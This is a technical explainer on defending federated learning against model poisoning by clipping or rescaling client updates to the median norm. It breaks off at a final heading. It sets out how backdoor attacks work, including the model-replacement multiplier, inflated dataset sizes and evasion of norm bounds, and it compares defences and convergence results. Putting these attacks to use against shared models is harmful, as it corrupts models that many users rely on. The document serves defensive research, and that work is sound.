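# Scaling client updates to the median norm as a defence in federated learning

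## How federated averaging lets one client dominate

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Google researchers coined the name. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) described phones that train a shared model together while a central server coordinates them. The photos and typed text stay on the phones, which send the server only changes to the model. Companies have since used the method for next-word prediction in Gboard (Google's phone keyboard) and credit rating for small businesses at the Chinese bank WeBank, according to *SoK*, a benchmark review by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025).

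The server averages the clients' updates, and a single update can move an average by any amount. One client can therefore determine the result alone by sending a large enough update. A common defence takes every update whose norm exceeds the median for that round and scales it down to the median norm.

### One training round

The parties that hold data are the clients, and the model they share is the global model. In practice it is a neural network, which for present purposes is a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training proceeds in rounds:

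1. The server picks some clients at random. These are the round's cohort.
2. It sends each of them the current global model.
3. Each client trains its copy on its own data, usually passing over the data several times and nudging the parameters to reduce the error.
4. Each client subtracts the global model it received from the model it ended up with, and sends back the difference. This difference is the client update.
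5. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the global model, which becomes the starting point of the next round.

McMahan and colleagues had the server average whole models instead of differences. Since everyone in the cohort starts from the same model, the two come to the same thing. In symbols, for a cohort of m clients:

w_new = w + η × (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + … + nₘΔₘ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

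Here w is the global model, Δ₁ is the first client's update and n₁ is the number of training examples that client has. The factor η is the server's learning rate, which equals 1 when the server applies the average in full.

The weights n₁, n₂ and so on are vulnerable to manipulation because the server can't count examples it never receives. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) point out in *FLAME*, a defence against the attacks described below, that an attacker can gain weight by reporting a huge dataset. They weight every client equally, as much earlier work did. The arithmetic below uses equal weights and η = 1, which reduces the formula to w plus the plain average of the updates.

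McMahan and colleagues averaged two neural networks that read handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. When the networks had started from different random parameters, their average was bad. When they had started from the same parameters, the average made smaller errors on the full training set than either network did. Federated averaging relies on this second result, since every round restarts all clients from one model. It also relies on each client being free to change the model to fit its own data, so limiting those changes may make the model worse.

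### Length and direction

An update is a vector with one entry per parameter. The image classifier in the best-known attack experiments has 2.7 million parameters, and *FedLNS*, a 2026 paper on federated language models, reports millions or billions for such models. Most of what follows needs only two properties of the vector, its norm and its direction. The norm is the vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the direction is the set of proportions between the entries.

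An attacker can choose the length of an update without changing its direction. For example, the update (3, 4) has norm √(9 + 16) = 5. Multiplying it by ten gives (30, 40), which has norm 50 and the same direction. Nguyen and colleagues compare directions by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which doesn't change when either vector is multiplied by a positive number.

In a plain average over ten clients, each update moves the global model by a tenth of the update's length. The combined move is shorter than the sum of these ten moves because the updates point in different directions. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) found that the updates of honest clients (those that follow the training procedure on their own data) were almost at right angles to one another. Nine perpendicular updates of norm 1 have a sum of norm √9 = 3, so after division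 by ten they move the model by 0.3.

### What the attacker controls

Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume an attacker who has taken over one or a few clients, such as phones infected with malware. On those clients, the attacker chooses the training data, controls how training runs, and can alter the trained model before sending it. The attacker can also change tactics from round to round, but does not control the server's averaging or the training on honest clients. Researchers call an attack data poisoning if it changes only the training data, and model poisoning if it tampers with the training process or the update itself.

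Papers differ widely in how many clients they assume the attacker controls. Nguyen and colleagues allow anything under half. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, assume less than 5% of a round's cohort, on the grounds that real systems draw small cohorts from hundreds of thousands of clients.

The attacker also does not choose the round in which its client takes part. This hardly matters in a small system. With 100 clients and ten drawn per round, a single malicious client has a one in ten chance of being drawn each time, and the chance that it is never drawn in 100 rounds is about 0.003%. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts realistic deployments at ten million users or more, with 100 to 1,000 drawn per round. At that scale, one infected phone would be drawn on average once every ten thousand rounds or more, so an attacker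 needs many phones.

The server receives vectors of numbers from the clients but none of their data. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that it cannot check where an update came from or whether it is correct. Often the server cannot even see individual updates, because secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects clients' privacy, reveals only their sum. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that a server in this position cannot detect a malicious update. That was true of the protocol they considered, but Lycklama and colleagues later built a version in which each client attaches a cryptographic proof that its update stays within a size limit, so the server can enforce the limit without seeing the update.

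### Backdoors and how to score them

An attacker could wreck the global model, but the operator would notice the accuracy falling. A backdoor is harder to notice because it makes the model give the attacker's chosen output on certain inputs but work normally on all others.

The standard example comes from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their attacker wanted the global model to label green cars as birds. The attacker's client trained on 27 of the collection's 30 photographs of green cars, relabelled as birds, and the researchers kept the other three for testing. Any unedited photograph of a green car can set off this backdoor, while other backdoors respond to a trigger that the attacker adds to the input, such as a small pattern of pixels in an image.

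Such an attack is scored on its success rate and on main-task accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of backdoor inputs on which the global model gives the attacker's chosen output. If the model labels 950 of 1,000 green-car pictures "bird", the rate is 95%. For triggers that can go on any image, *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) counts only test images from outside the attacker's target class, because a real bird labelled "bird" is no evidence of a backdoor. Main-task accuracy is the global model's accuracy on ordinary test data.

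Neither attack success rate nor main-task accuracy means much alone. A model that answers "bird" to everything has a perfect attack success rate but a main-task accuracy of only 10%, since one CIFAR-10 picture in ten is a bird. The attacker wants both numbers high, while the defender wants an attack success rate near zero with no loss of main-task accuracy.

### Model replacement

The obvious attack, training on the mislabelled cars and submitting the result, mostly fails against federated averaging. Dividing by the cohort size shrinks the malicious contribution, and later rounds of honest training remove what is left. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this attack with one client in one round, it did not plant the backdoor.

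Their remedy was multiplication. Suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model X, starting from the global model w. The honest update would be u = X − w. Let u have norm 1, like the updates of the nine honest clients in the cohort. If the attacker sends u, it moves the global model by 0.1, while the honest clients together move it by about 0.3. If the attacker sends 10u, the ten cancels the division by ten:

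w_new = w + (10u + sum of honest updates) / 10 = X + (sum of honest updates) / 10

The global model is now the attacker's model, displaced by about 0.3. Even if all nine honest updates pointed directly against the attacker's step of 1, they would undo only 0.9 of it. This is the model replacement attack. It need not damage the main task, because the attacker trains X on a mixture of backdoor and ordinary images. In these experiments, each batch of 64 held 20 backdoor images and 44 ordinary ones.

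The attacker needs a factor of ten when the server takes a plain average over ten clients. In general, the factor is the number of clients in the round divided by η, the fraction of their average update that the server applies. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the server drew ten clients out of 100 each round and applied a tenth of their average, so the factor was 100. An attacker who doesn't know these settings can raise the factor a little every round and watch how the global model responds. The factor doesn't have to be exact, since the researchers found that the attack still worked well with factors too small to replace the model completely.

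A single malicious client in a single round raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without reducing main-task accuracy. The backdoor then faded gradually. Over repeated rounds, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a data-poisoning attacker with 20%. The green-car test is weak evidence because its 1,000 test images were rotated and cropped copies of three held-out photographs. But the same method also worked on a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts, so the result is unlikely to be due to the choice of photographs.

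A fairer complaint about Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiments is that only the attacker had pictures of green cars, so no honest client was teaching the model the right answer. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the attacker's targets. The attack's success then depended heavily on the share of malicious clients, and it fell off once that share dropped below 1%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had expected something similar, writing that when honest data resemble the backdoor inputs, the attack still succeeds but the model loses the backdoor sooner. A 2026 paper on game-theoretic defences describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. That seems about right for a keyboard with millions of users, but the arithmetic that lets one client dominate holds for any server that takes a plain average.

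Multiplying an update to cancel the division also makes it longer. The update 10u is ten times as long as u, and it stands out among honest updates of norm 1. Sun and colleagues studied a handwriting task with 30 clients per round, where the multiplier is 30. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2. An attacker whose backdoor needs an update of norm 1 must send one of norm 30. To send one of norm 3, which would barely stand out, the attacker has to fit the whole backdoor into a change of norm 0.1 before multiplying. The server can notice a norm of 30 without knowing the trigger or seeing any data. Defences that limit the size of updates rely on this, whether they clip the long ones or rescale all of them to a common norm.

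### Why honest updates differ in size

Honest updates vary in size, so there is no single normal size for judging whether an update is abnormally large. The main reason is heterogeneity, the differences between clients' data. One person's phone reflects that person's habits, one hospital's scans reflect its region's patients, and some clients may hold examples of only a few of the classes the model has to learn. As a result, honest updates also point in different directions.

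The updates also differ in length, partly because clients take different numbers of training steps. In federated averaging a client takes one step per batch of examples, so with five passes and batches of 20, a client with 100 examples takes 25 steps and a client with 1,000 takes 250. The client that takes more steps will usually end up further from where it started. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, name the model's architecture and the clients' learning rate as further causes. Leaving out the shortest and longest tenth of updates, they found norms from 0.22 to 135 across six public tasks. Within one task, built from Shakespeare's text, norms ranged from 0.25 to 3.6 over the course of training.

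Norms also change during training, and they usually fall. Nguyen and colleagues plotted the average norm of honest updates on three datasets and saw it decline over the rounds in each. As the model fits the data better, each client has less to correct. Norms don't always keep falling. When Google trained Gboard's language models with a running estimate of the median norm, the estimate stabilised, and the engineers could fix the norm limit at 5. Andrew and colleagues warn that how norms will change is hard to predict without prior knowledge of the system.

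Defending with a fixed norm limit is harder when honest norms fall during training. If honest norms start at 2 and fall to 0.5, and the server sets its limit at 2 in the first round, a malicious client can eventually send an update four times as long as an honest one without exceeding the limit. Model replacement also works best late in training, because honest updates are then small and largely cancel one another.

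## Clipping to a bound and rescaling to a common norm

A server that uses median scaling avoids a stale limit by setting a new one every round. It waits for the cohort's updates, computes their norms and takes the median, S. It can then apply either of two rules. Clipping shrinks every update longer than S to norm S and leaves the others alone. Rescaling gives every update norm S, so long updates shrink and short ones grow. For an update Δ with norm ‖Δ‖, the formulas are:

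clip(Δ) = Δ × min(1, S/‖Δ‖)

rescale(Δ) = Δ × S/‖Δ‖

Clipping and rescaling each multiply the whole update vector by one positive number, which can change its length but not its direction. Some papers write clipping as division by max(1, ‖Δ‖/S), which is equivalent.

Suppose five clients send updates with norms 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 20, and the last comes from an attacker. The median is 1.0.

| Norm sent | Clipping factor | Norm after clipping | Rescaling factor | Norm after rescaling |
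|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 |

In a plain average, the attacker's update would move the global model by 20/5 = 4, while the other four clients together could move it by at most 0.68, if their updates all pointed the same way. Both rules reduce the attacker's effect to 0.2. The honest clients can then move the model by up to 0.64 under clipping and 0.8 under rescaling, because rescaling lengthens updates shorter than the median norm and clipping leaves them unchanged.

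Das, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Convergence of Differentially Private Federated Learning on Non-Lipschitz Objectives* that clipping and rescaling give the same result when no update is shorter than the reference norm. When the reference is the median, roughly half the updates are shorter, so the choice between the two rules usually matters.

Much of the research on clipping comes from differential privacy, a formal guarantee that a trained model reveals little about any one participant. Systems achieve it by limiting each client's contribution and adding random noise. In many of these systems, the client clips its own update before sending it. This doesn't work as a defence because a malicious client would skip the clipping, so the server has to scale the update itself or check a proof that the client has done so. *Taming Fat-Tailed ("Heavier-Tailed" with Potentially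 Infinite Variance) Noise in Federated Learning* (2022) describes clipping either the returned update or every training step. A server can do the first but not the second, since it never sees the individual steps.

### Why reported dataset sizes undo the limit

The attacker's limit of 0.2 holds only if the server gives all five clients equal weight. If the server weights updates by reported dataset size, which it can't check, the attacker can exceed the limit by overstating its size. If all five clients report 100 examples, the attacker's clipped update gets a fifth of the weight. If the attacker reports 9,600 and the four honest clients still report 100 each, its update gets 96% of the weight and moves the model by 0.96.

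The attacker then no longer needs an update with a large norm. Sun and colleagues give the multiplier for model replacement, with dataset weights and a learning rate of 1, as the total number of examples in the round divided by the attacker's number of examples. An attacker with 9,600 of the 10,000 examples needs a multiplier of 1.04 instead of 5. It can train a backdoored model whose update has norm 1, which the median rule does not shrink, and send that update without multiplying it. The global model then ends the round within about 0.07 of the attacker's model.

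Scaling still helps a little here, because a weighted average of vectors with norm at most S also has norm at most S, whatever the weights. The attacker therefore can't move the model by 4, but one client again determines the result of the round.

Weighting all clients equally prevents a client from gaining influence by inflating its example count, but it also gives a client with ten examples as much weight as one with a thousand. A server that wants to keep some weighting can cap the count it accepts. It can also multiply each update by the client's count before scaling, so that an inflated count only lengthens a vector that the scaling then shortens. In that case, it must divide the sum by a number that no single client can inflate.

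### Operations that resemble median scaling

A server could instead drop updates with abnormal norms. This works better against an attacker who sends an update of norm 20 without expecting a check, because the update is removed rather than clipped to norm 1.0. But Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the threshold and stays within it, and against such an attacker dropping and clipping have the same effect. Dropping is much worse for honest clients, since removing every update above the median would discard almost half the cohort each round.

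Coordinate-wise clipping limits each entry of an update separately, which can change the update's direction. With a limit of 3, the update (3, 4) becomes (3, 3), a turn of about eight degrees. Clipping the same update to norm 3 gives (1.8, 2.4), which keeps the original direction. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) draws this distinction for a defence that clips whole updates to the median of all norms seen so far in training, rather than the current round's median. If honest norms fall during training, the historical median stays above the current one, so an attacker can send a larger update than the current median would allow.

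Median scaling is also easy to confuse with the coordinate-wise median, a robust aggregation rule that replaces the average with the median of each parameter. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi show that the coordinate-wise median can fail even without an attacker. Suppose an odd number of clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median is always +1 or −1. Median scaling leaves these updates unchanged because every norm is 1, so the server averages them as usual.

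Karimireddy and colleagues propose centred clipping, which measures length from a reference point v instead of from zero:

result = v + average of (Δ − v) × min(1, τ/‖Δ − v‖)

By default, v is the previous round's aggregate and the server applies the formula once. The operator chooses the limit τ. Suppose the honest updates lie near (10, 0) and an attacker sends (−10, 0). All the norms are about 10, so median scaling barely changes the attacker's update. Centred clipping with v = (10, 0) and τ = 1 computes the difference (−20, 0), shrinks it to (−1, 0), and counts the attacker's update as (9, 0).

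That works because the honest updates lie close together. Karimireddy and colleagues prove their guarantee for honest vectors drawn independently from one distribution, with at most 10% of clients malicious. At 10%, the guarantee allows an error of 20 times the typical distance between two honest vectors, though they say they did not try to tighten it. In federated learning, honest updates are often nearly perpendicular to one another, so centring gains little. For example, nine perpendicular updates of norm 1 each lie 0.94 from their average, so even a perfect choice of v would let the server lower its limit by only 6%.

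The server can also take the reference norm from outside the cohort. In *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small clean dataset of about 100 examples and trains on it each round as if it were a client. It rescales every client's update to the norm of its own update, then averages them with weights that depend on how well their directions agree with its own. Malicious clients can't influence this norm, however many there are. But someone has to collect the data, and it must resemble what the clients hold. Google, for example, had employees type with Gboard to create such a set.

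*FLTrust* deliberately enlarges short updates, on the reasoning that they more likely come from honest clients and that enlarging them dilutes the malicious ones. This makes sense if attackers scale up their updates, but an attacker who knows the rule can send a backdoored update of norm 0.1 and let the server enlarge it. The common norm still limits the size of the attacker's update, but a short update is no longer evidence that a client is honest.

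The last related method rescales each layer of the model separately. A neural network consists of layers, groups of parameters that process the input one after another. FedDet, the defence in *A Robust and Efficient Federated Learning Algorithm against Adaptive Model Poisoning Attacks* by Yang, Gu and He, splits each client's update into layers, rescales each layer to the median norm for that layer, and averages the results. It does this because a single norm for millions of parameters can hide a large change to a small part of the model. Suppose honest clients typically change a large layer by 3 and a small layer by 0.1, for a total norm of √(9 + 0.01), or about 3.0. An attacker who changes the large layer by 2.5 and the small one by 1.6 has a total norm of 2.97. Median scaling of the whole update would not shrink this update, although the small layer has moved 16 times as far as usual.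 FedDet would cut that layer's change to 0.1. It also alters the direction of the whole update, because each layer is scaled by its own factor. Yang and colleagues tested FedDet against attacks that aim to ruin accuracy, so it is unclear how well it stops backdoors.

Scaling updates rather than whole models also matters. *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three clients and one parameter. The best value is −0.5 for two of the clients and 7 for the third, so the best shared value is 2. If the server clips the models to norm 1, their average can never exceed 1, however long training lasts. Clipping the updates to norm 1 limits only the length of each step, so training can still reach 2 over many steps.

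### What honest clients lose

Clipping at the median norm shrinks every honest update above it, which is about half of them if nobody is attacking. The shrunk updates come mostly from clients with a lot of data or with data that the global model fits badly, so clipping increases the relative influence of clients with small updates.

Clipping distorts the average more when the longer norms lie further above S. A lemma in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) limits how far clipping can move the honest average. If clipping shrinks c of the n honest updates, the square of that distance is at most c/n² times the sum of the squared excesses over the clipping threshold. Only one of the four honest clients in the table exceeds the median, by 0.2, so the average moves by at most 0.2/4 = 0.05. Rescaling also lengthens the updates of norm 0.4 and 0.8, by 0.6 and 0.2. The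 three changes in norm total 1.0, so rescaling can move the honest average by up to 1.0/4 = 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy clipping loses when there is no attacker. They trained without clipping, recorded the average update norm, and trained again with the bound at half that average, which is probably stricter than the median. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, lost 3.6% on handwritten digits and 7.3% on CIFAR-10 when the clients held dissimilar data. ResNet-18, a later design, lost 0.1% and 1.55%. Both lost less when the clients' data were alike. The spread of the norms explains most of this pattern. ResNet-18's updates had similar norms, so the bound shrank them all by similar factors, while AlexNet's norms varied more. The accuracy lost to clipping therefore depends heavily on the model.

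Rescaling also amplifies small updates, which clipping leaves unchanged. When S is 1, it multiplies an update of norm 0.01 by 100. If that update came from a client with only a few examples, much of what the server amplifies is noise. The same happens with a client whose data the model already fits well, because its updates are small and mostly reflect which examples were sampled in training.

Rescaling to a fixed norm also stops steps from getting shorter as training converges. For example, if a single client trains a single parameter that is 0.3 away from its best value, an honest update has length 0.3 and reaches that value exactly. Rescaled to norm 1, the update overshoots by 0.7, the next one returns the parameter to where it started, and the cycle repeats. Using the median norm S reduces this problem, because S falls when most clients' updates get shorter. However, if one client has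 converged and the others have not, its update is still stretched to S.

A zero update has norm 0, so rescaling it means dividing by zero. Das and colleagues exclude the zero vector from the definition, but a client with nothing to learn may send a zero update, and a malicious client can send one to crash the round. The simplest fix is to leave zero updates at zero. In *Smoothed Normalization for Efficient Distributed Private Optimization* (2025), Shulgin, Khirirat and Richtárik study a rule that divides by α + ‖Δ‖ instead of ‖Δ‖, for some positive α. With α = 0.1 and a reference norm of 1, an update of norm 1 is rescaled to 0.91 and one of norm 0.001 to 0.01. A tiny α of the kind programmers add to avoid division by zero would prevent the crash but do little to limit the amplification of small updates.

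### When honest clients disagree

Changing the lengths of updates biases the model when updates of different lengths also point in different directions. Suppose ten honest clients train a model with a single parameter x. The best value is x = 0 for seven of them and x = 10 for the other three, and each client trains until it reaches its own best value. The average squared error is lowest at x = 3. A model at x = 3 stays there under plain averaging, because the seven updates of −3 and three updates of +7 cancel.

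At x = 3, seven updates have norm 3 and three have norm 7, so the median is 3. Clipping cuts the three longer updates to +3. The average becomes (−21 + 9)/10 = −1.2, and the model moves to 1.8. In the next round the majority's updates have norm 1.8, so the median is 1.8 and clipping cuts the minority's updates to that norm. The model goes to 1.08, then to 0.65, and on towards 0. Rescaling gives the same numbers, because no update is shorter than the median. The three clients have 30% of the data but no influence on where the model settles.

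A fixed bound does less damage here. With the bound at 1, the model settles at x = 0.43, where the majority's seven updates of −0.43 balance three clipped updates of +1. The median is worse in this example because it falls along with the majority's updates, which lowers the limit on the minority's updates. Real updates never shrink to zero, since clients train on different examples and their updates always contain some noise. If every update also has a random part of length 1 at right angles to the disagreement, the median can't fall below 1 and the model settles near 0.47, which is still far from 3.

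The same mechanism causes the bias and provides the protection. If the three clients were attackers trying to move the model to 10, keeping it near 0 would be the desired result. A server cannot distinguish three attackers from three hospitals with unusual patients by norms alone.

Rescaling can also fail where clipping succeeds. Shulgin and colleagues describe two clients with best values 3 and −3, so that the best shared value is 0. At x = 2, one client pulls upwards with strength 1 and the other downwards with strength 5. Rescaling makes the pulls equal, so they cancel and the model stays at 2, as it would at any other starting point between −3 and 3. Clipping to the median strength, 3, reduces the downward pull to 3 and leaves the upward pull at 1, so the model moves to 1, then to 0.5, and on towards 0.

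### What convergence proofs assume

Proofs that training converges usually show that the gradient of the average error shrinks towards zero. A client's gradient is a vector that points in the direction in which its error rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of that rise. A training step moves in the opposite direction. Clipping complicates these proofs because it can change the direction of the average update.

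Zhang and colleagues study federated averaging with updates clipped to a fixed bound. They assume that gradients change gradually as the model changes, that no gradient exceeds some maximum length, and that clients' gradients differ from the overall gradient by a limited amount. Under these assumptions, they prove the usual convergence rate with additional error terms from clipping. One source of this error is randomness in each client's training, which a client can remove by using all its data at every step. The other is the difference between clients' typical norms. This error remains however much data clients use per step and however many rounds the server runs, unless clipping shrinks every client's update by the same factor.

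Clipping can improve the result when clients train for many steps on their own data. Plain averaging is then already biased, because each client has moved far towards its own best model. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three clients, one parameter and a best shared value of 0. If every client trains to completion, plain averaging settles at 13/9, or about 1.44. With clipping at 1, it settles at 2/3, because the bound limits the update from the client whose best value is furthest away. With a single training step per round, clipping does worse, stopping at 1/2 while plain averaging reaches 0.

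Assuming a maximum gradient length avoids much of the difficulty, because if the clipping bound is at least as long as any update can be, clipping never happens and there is no bias to analyse. Shulgin and colleagues point out that the assumption excludes even simple quadratic errors like those in the examples above, where the gradient grows without limit as the model moves away from the minimum. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) also criticises existing work for typically ignoring the effect of clipping in this way.

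Das and colleagues do without it. They prove convergence for clipped and for rescaled updates, both with privacy noise, when each client's error is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). Neural networks don't satisfy convexity. The more telling condition for median scaling is on the bound itself:

bound ≥ 4 × E × √(L × D)

E is the number of local training steps, L measures how fast gradients change, and D is the largest gap between any client's error at the best shared model and the lowest error it could reach alone. In the example with seven clients at 0 and three at 10, one training step can take a client to its best value, so E = 1 and L = 1. D is 24.5, which makes the required bound almost 20. At the best shared model, x = 3, the updates have norms 3 and 7, and the median is 3. In general, the condition requires a bound at least 2.8 times the longest honest update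 at the best shared model. The theorem thus covers only bounds that clip nobody once the model has reached that point, and a median bound can't satisfy it.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar workaround to show that clipped averaging can reach the best solution in linear regression. They make the clients' learning rate so small that every update at the solution is within the bound. This works for a fixed bound but not for the median, because halving every update also halves the median, and the same clients remain above it.

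Das and colleagues found that rescaling should beat clipping when the starting model is poor and the clients' data are not too different, or when training runs for very many rounds. This is because the privacy noise is proportional to the bound and stays the same size throughout training. Once honest updates fall well below the bound, clipping leaves them small relative to the noise, whereas rescaling lengthens them to the bound. They tested this on three image datasets, using linear classifiers and clients with at most five classes each, and tuned the bound separately for each rule. Rescaling was more accurate by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points under the weaker privacy setting and by 0.9 to 1.4 points under the stricter one. This argument for rescaling does not apply if the server adds no noise, and it is much weaker if the server takes the bound from the median, because the bound then falls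 with the updates.

Without such assumptions, both rules can fail to converge. *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* (2025) notes that plain clipped training can fail on clients with dissimilar data, even without noise. *First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL* (Shulgin, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion for clipped and rescaled client updates, and fixes the problem with error feedback. Each client keeps a running memory of what it has sent. Each round, it compares its new update with that memory, shortens the difference to a norm of at most 1, and adds a fixed fraction of it to the memory. The server keeps the corresponding running average. Over many rounds the memory approaches the full update, and the bias from shortening fades. The convergence proof then needs neither convexity nor a limit on how much clients differ.

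The repair undermines the defence, though. A malicious client can send the same vector of norm 1 in every round, and the server's running average accumulates it. The attacker's contribution is then limited in how fast it grows but not in its final size. The method also has every client update its memory in every round, whether or not it communicates with the server, which is plausible for a dozen hospitals but not for millions of phones.

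### Fedward's objection and the multiplier

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), whose defence *Fedward* clusters the updates before clipping them, object to FLAME's use of the median as its clipping bound. They argue that if few clients are malicious, median clipping removes most of the honest clients' critical information. The server loses this information to guard against a cohort that is almost half malicious, when perhaps one client in a hundred is.

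Clipping to the median norm leaves at least half the updates unchanged and shortens the rest without changing their direction, so "most" is too strong. In the five-client example, the one honest client above the median loses a sixth of its update's length. But the objection is reasonable when honest clients' norms vary widely, as the AlexNet results suggest, and the two-group example shows that clipping can shorten the same clients' updates every round.

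Chen and colleagues let the bound depend on how many clients look honest. Their server finds the largest group of similar updates. If that group has 8 of 10 clients, the bound is the eighth norm in the list. The algorithm as printed doesn't sort the list, but the method makes sense only if the norms are sorted from smallest to largest. The bound is then near the 80th percentile instead of the median, so the server shrinks fewer honest updates.

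This makes the bound only as good as the clustering. If the clustering accepts all five clients in the table, the bound is the fifth norm, 20, and no update shrinks. Chen and colleagues report that in one setting, on a dataset of clothing images, about 14% of malicious models escaped their clustering. The median does not depend on clustering, which is a reason to keep it as the reference and loosen the bound in some other way.

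The usual way to loosen the bound is to multiply S by a factor above 1, such as 1.5. In the five-client example, a bound of 1.5 × S shrinks no honest update, but the attacker's contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Sun and colleagues saw almost no loss in main-task performance with a fixed bound of 3, well above the norms of most honest updates, which suggests that a moderately loose bound can spare honest clients.

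A multiplier doesn't remove every bias. With seven clients at 0 and three at 10, a bound of twice the median still lets the model drift to 0, only more slowly, because three updates of length 2x can't balance seven of length x. The model stays at 3 only if the multiplier is at least 7/3. A multiplier also helps only with clipping, because rescaling every update to 1.5 × S instead of S makes them all half as long again without changing their proportions, which is the same as raising the server's learning rate by half. With clipping, raising the bound to spare an honest client also raises the limit on an attacker's update in the same proportion.

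## Why the median rather than the mean, minimum or maximum

In median scaling the reference norm comes from the cohort's own updates, and malicious clients supply some of those. The argument for taking the median, and not some other summary of the norms, has four premises:

1. The server has to work out the reference from the norms it receives, because a suitable value depends on the model, the training settings and the clients' data, and it changes during training.
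2. The server can't tell which norms come from malicious clients, and those clients can send any norm they like.
3. A reference that is far too high lets a malicious client dominate the average, and one close to zero stops the model from learning.
4. More than half of the cohort is honest.

If these hold, the server needs a statistic that a minority of clients cannot push far up or down. The median has this property, but the mean, minimum and maximum don't.

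Experiments by Lycklama and colleagues support the claim that no single fixed bound suits every system. A bound of 0.1 slowed training on a handwriting task, and a bound of 10 was too loose to stop attacks reliably. On CIFAR-10, the same problems appeared at 1.0 and 30. When they set the bound to 1.5 times the median norm, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 on the handwriting task and from 1.96 to 2.81 on CIFAR-10. A server with clean data of its own can use that data to set the reference norm, as in *FLTrust*, but most servers have only the clients' norms.

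### The same cohort under two attacks

Suppose seven honest clients send updates with norms 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, and three malicious clients also send updates. The malicious clients can send updates with very large norms to raise the reference norm, or with norms near zero to lower it. The median of the ten norms is the average of the two middle values.

| Statistic | Honest clients only | Malicious clients send 100 | Malicious clients send nearly 0 |
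|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 30.7 | 0.7 |
| Maximum | 1.4 | 100 | 1.4 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.6 | nearly 0 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.15 | 0.85 |

Clipping to the maximum does nothing, because no update is longer than the longest one. The server ends up with a plain average.

The mean fails in the same way. With the mean of 30.7 as the bound, the three malicious clients can together move the global model by 3 × 30.7/10, or about 9.2, while the seven honest ones can move it by at most 0.7. With the median as the bound, the malicious clients can move it by about 0.35.

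A lone attacker can also still replace the model if the server clips to the mean norm. In the model replacement example, with nine honest updates of norm 1, the attacker needed a multiplier of ten. Against mean clipping, the attacker multiplies by 91 instead, which takes no extra effort. The mean norm becomes (9 + 91)/10 = 10, so the server clips the attacker's update to 10, and the division by ten leaves exactly the step the attacker wanted.

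Scaling to the minimum norm has the opposite weakness. A single client can send an update of almost no length, which shrinks every other update to almost nothing and stalls training in any round that includes that client. The attacker can't plant a backdoor this way, because its own update is just as small. It also can't use the minimum to dominate the average, because the minimum never exceeds the smallest honest norm.

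The minimum is a poor choice even when every client is honest. Clipping the seven honest updates to 0.6 reduces their combined length from 7.0 to 4.2. This reduction usually grows with the size of the cohort, because a larger cohort is more likely to include a client with very little data, whose small update then sets the bound for everyone.

If the server rescales every update to the same norm instead of clipping, no client gains a larger share of the average by raising the reference. But a mean of 30.7 would rescale all ten updates to that norm, and the global model would take a step about thirty times too long. An attacker could use this to wreck the model, though the attack would be hard to hide.

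### Breakdown points

The breakdown point of a statistic is the smallest share of malicious inputs that can push it to any value. For the mean of K numbers it is 1/K, as *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* notes, because an attacker who controls one number can move the mean to any value.

Norms can't be negative, so it helps to count separately how many malicious clients it takes to push a statistic arbitrarily high and how many it takes to push it to zero. For the k-th smallest of n norms, both counts are easy to derive:

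- To make the k-th smallest norm arbitrarily large, the attacker needs to leave fewer than k honest norms in the list. That takes n − k + 1 malicious clients.
- To make it zero, the attacker needs k zeros in the list. That takes k malicious clients.

The two counts always add up to n + 1, so a different rank can only improve protection in one direction by weakening it in the other. For a cohort of eleven, the counts are as follows.

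| Statistic | Malicious clients needed to push it arbitrarily high | Malicious clients needed to push it to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 11 | 1 |
| Median (6th smallest) | 6 | 6 |
| 9th smallest | 3 | 9 |
| Maximum | 1 | 11 |
| Mean | 1 | 11 |

The smaller of the two counts reaches six only at the median, which in this sense is the best choice when both attacks are equally concerning.

When the number of clients is even, the usual median averages the two middle values, which makes it easier to push up than down. With ten clients, five can push it arbitrarily high, but six have to send zeros to bring it to zero. If the server takes the lower middle value instead, pushing it arbitrarily high takes six clients and bringing it to zero takes five. This is probably the better convention for a defence against backdoors, since an excessive bound lets the attacker control the model, while a tiny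 one only slows training.

### How far a minority can move the median

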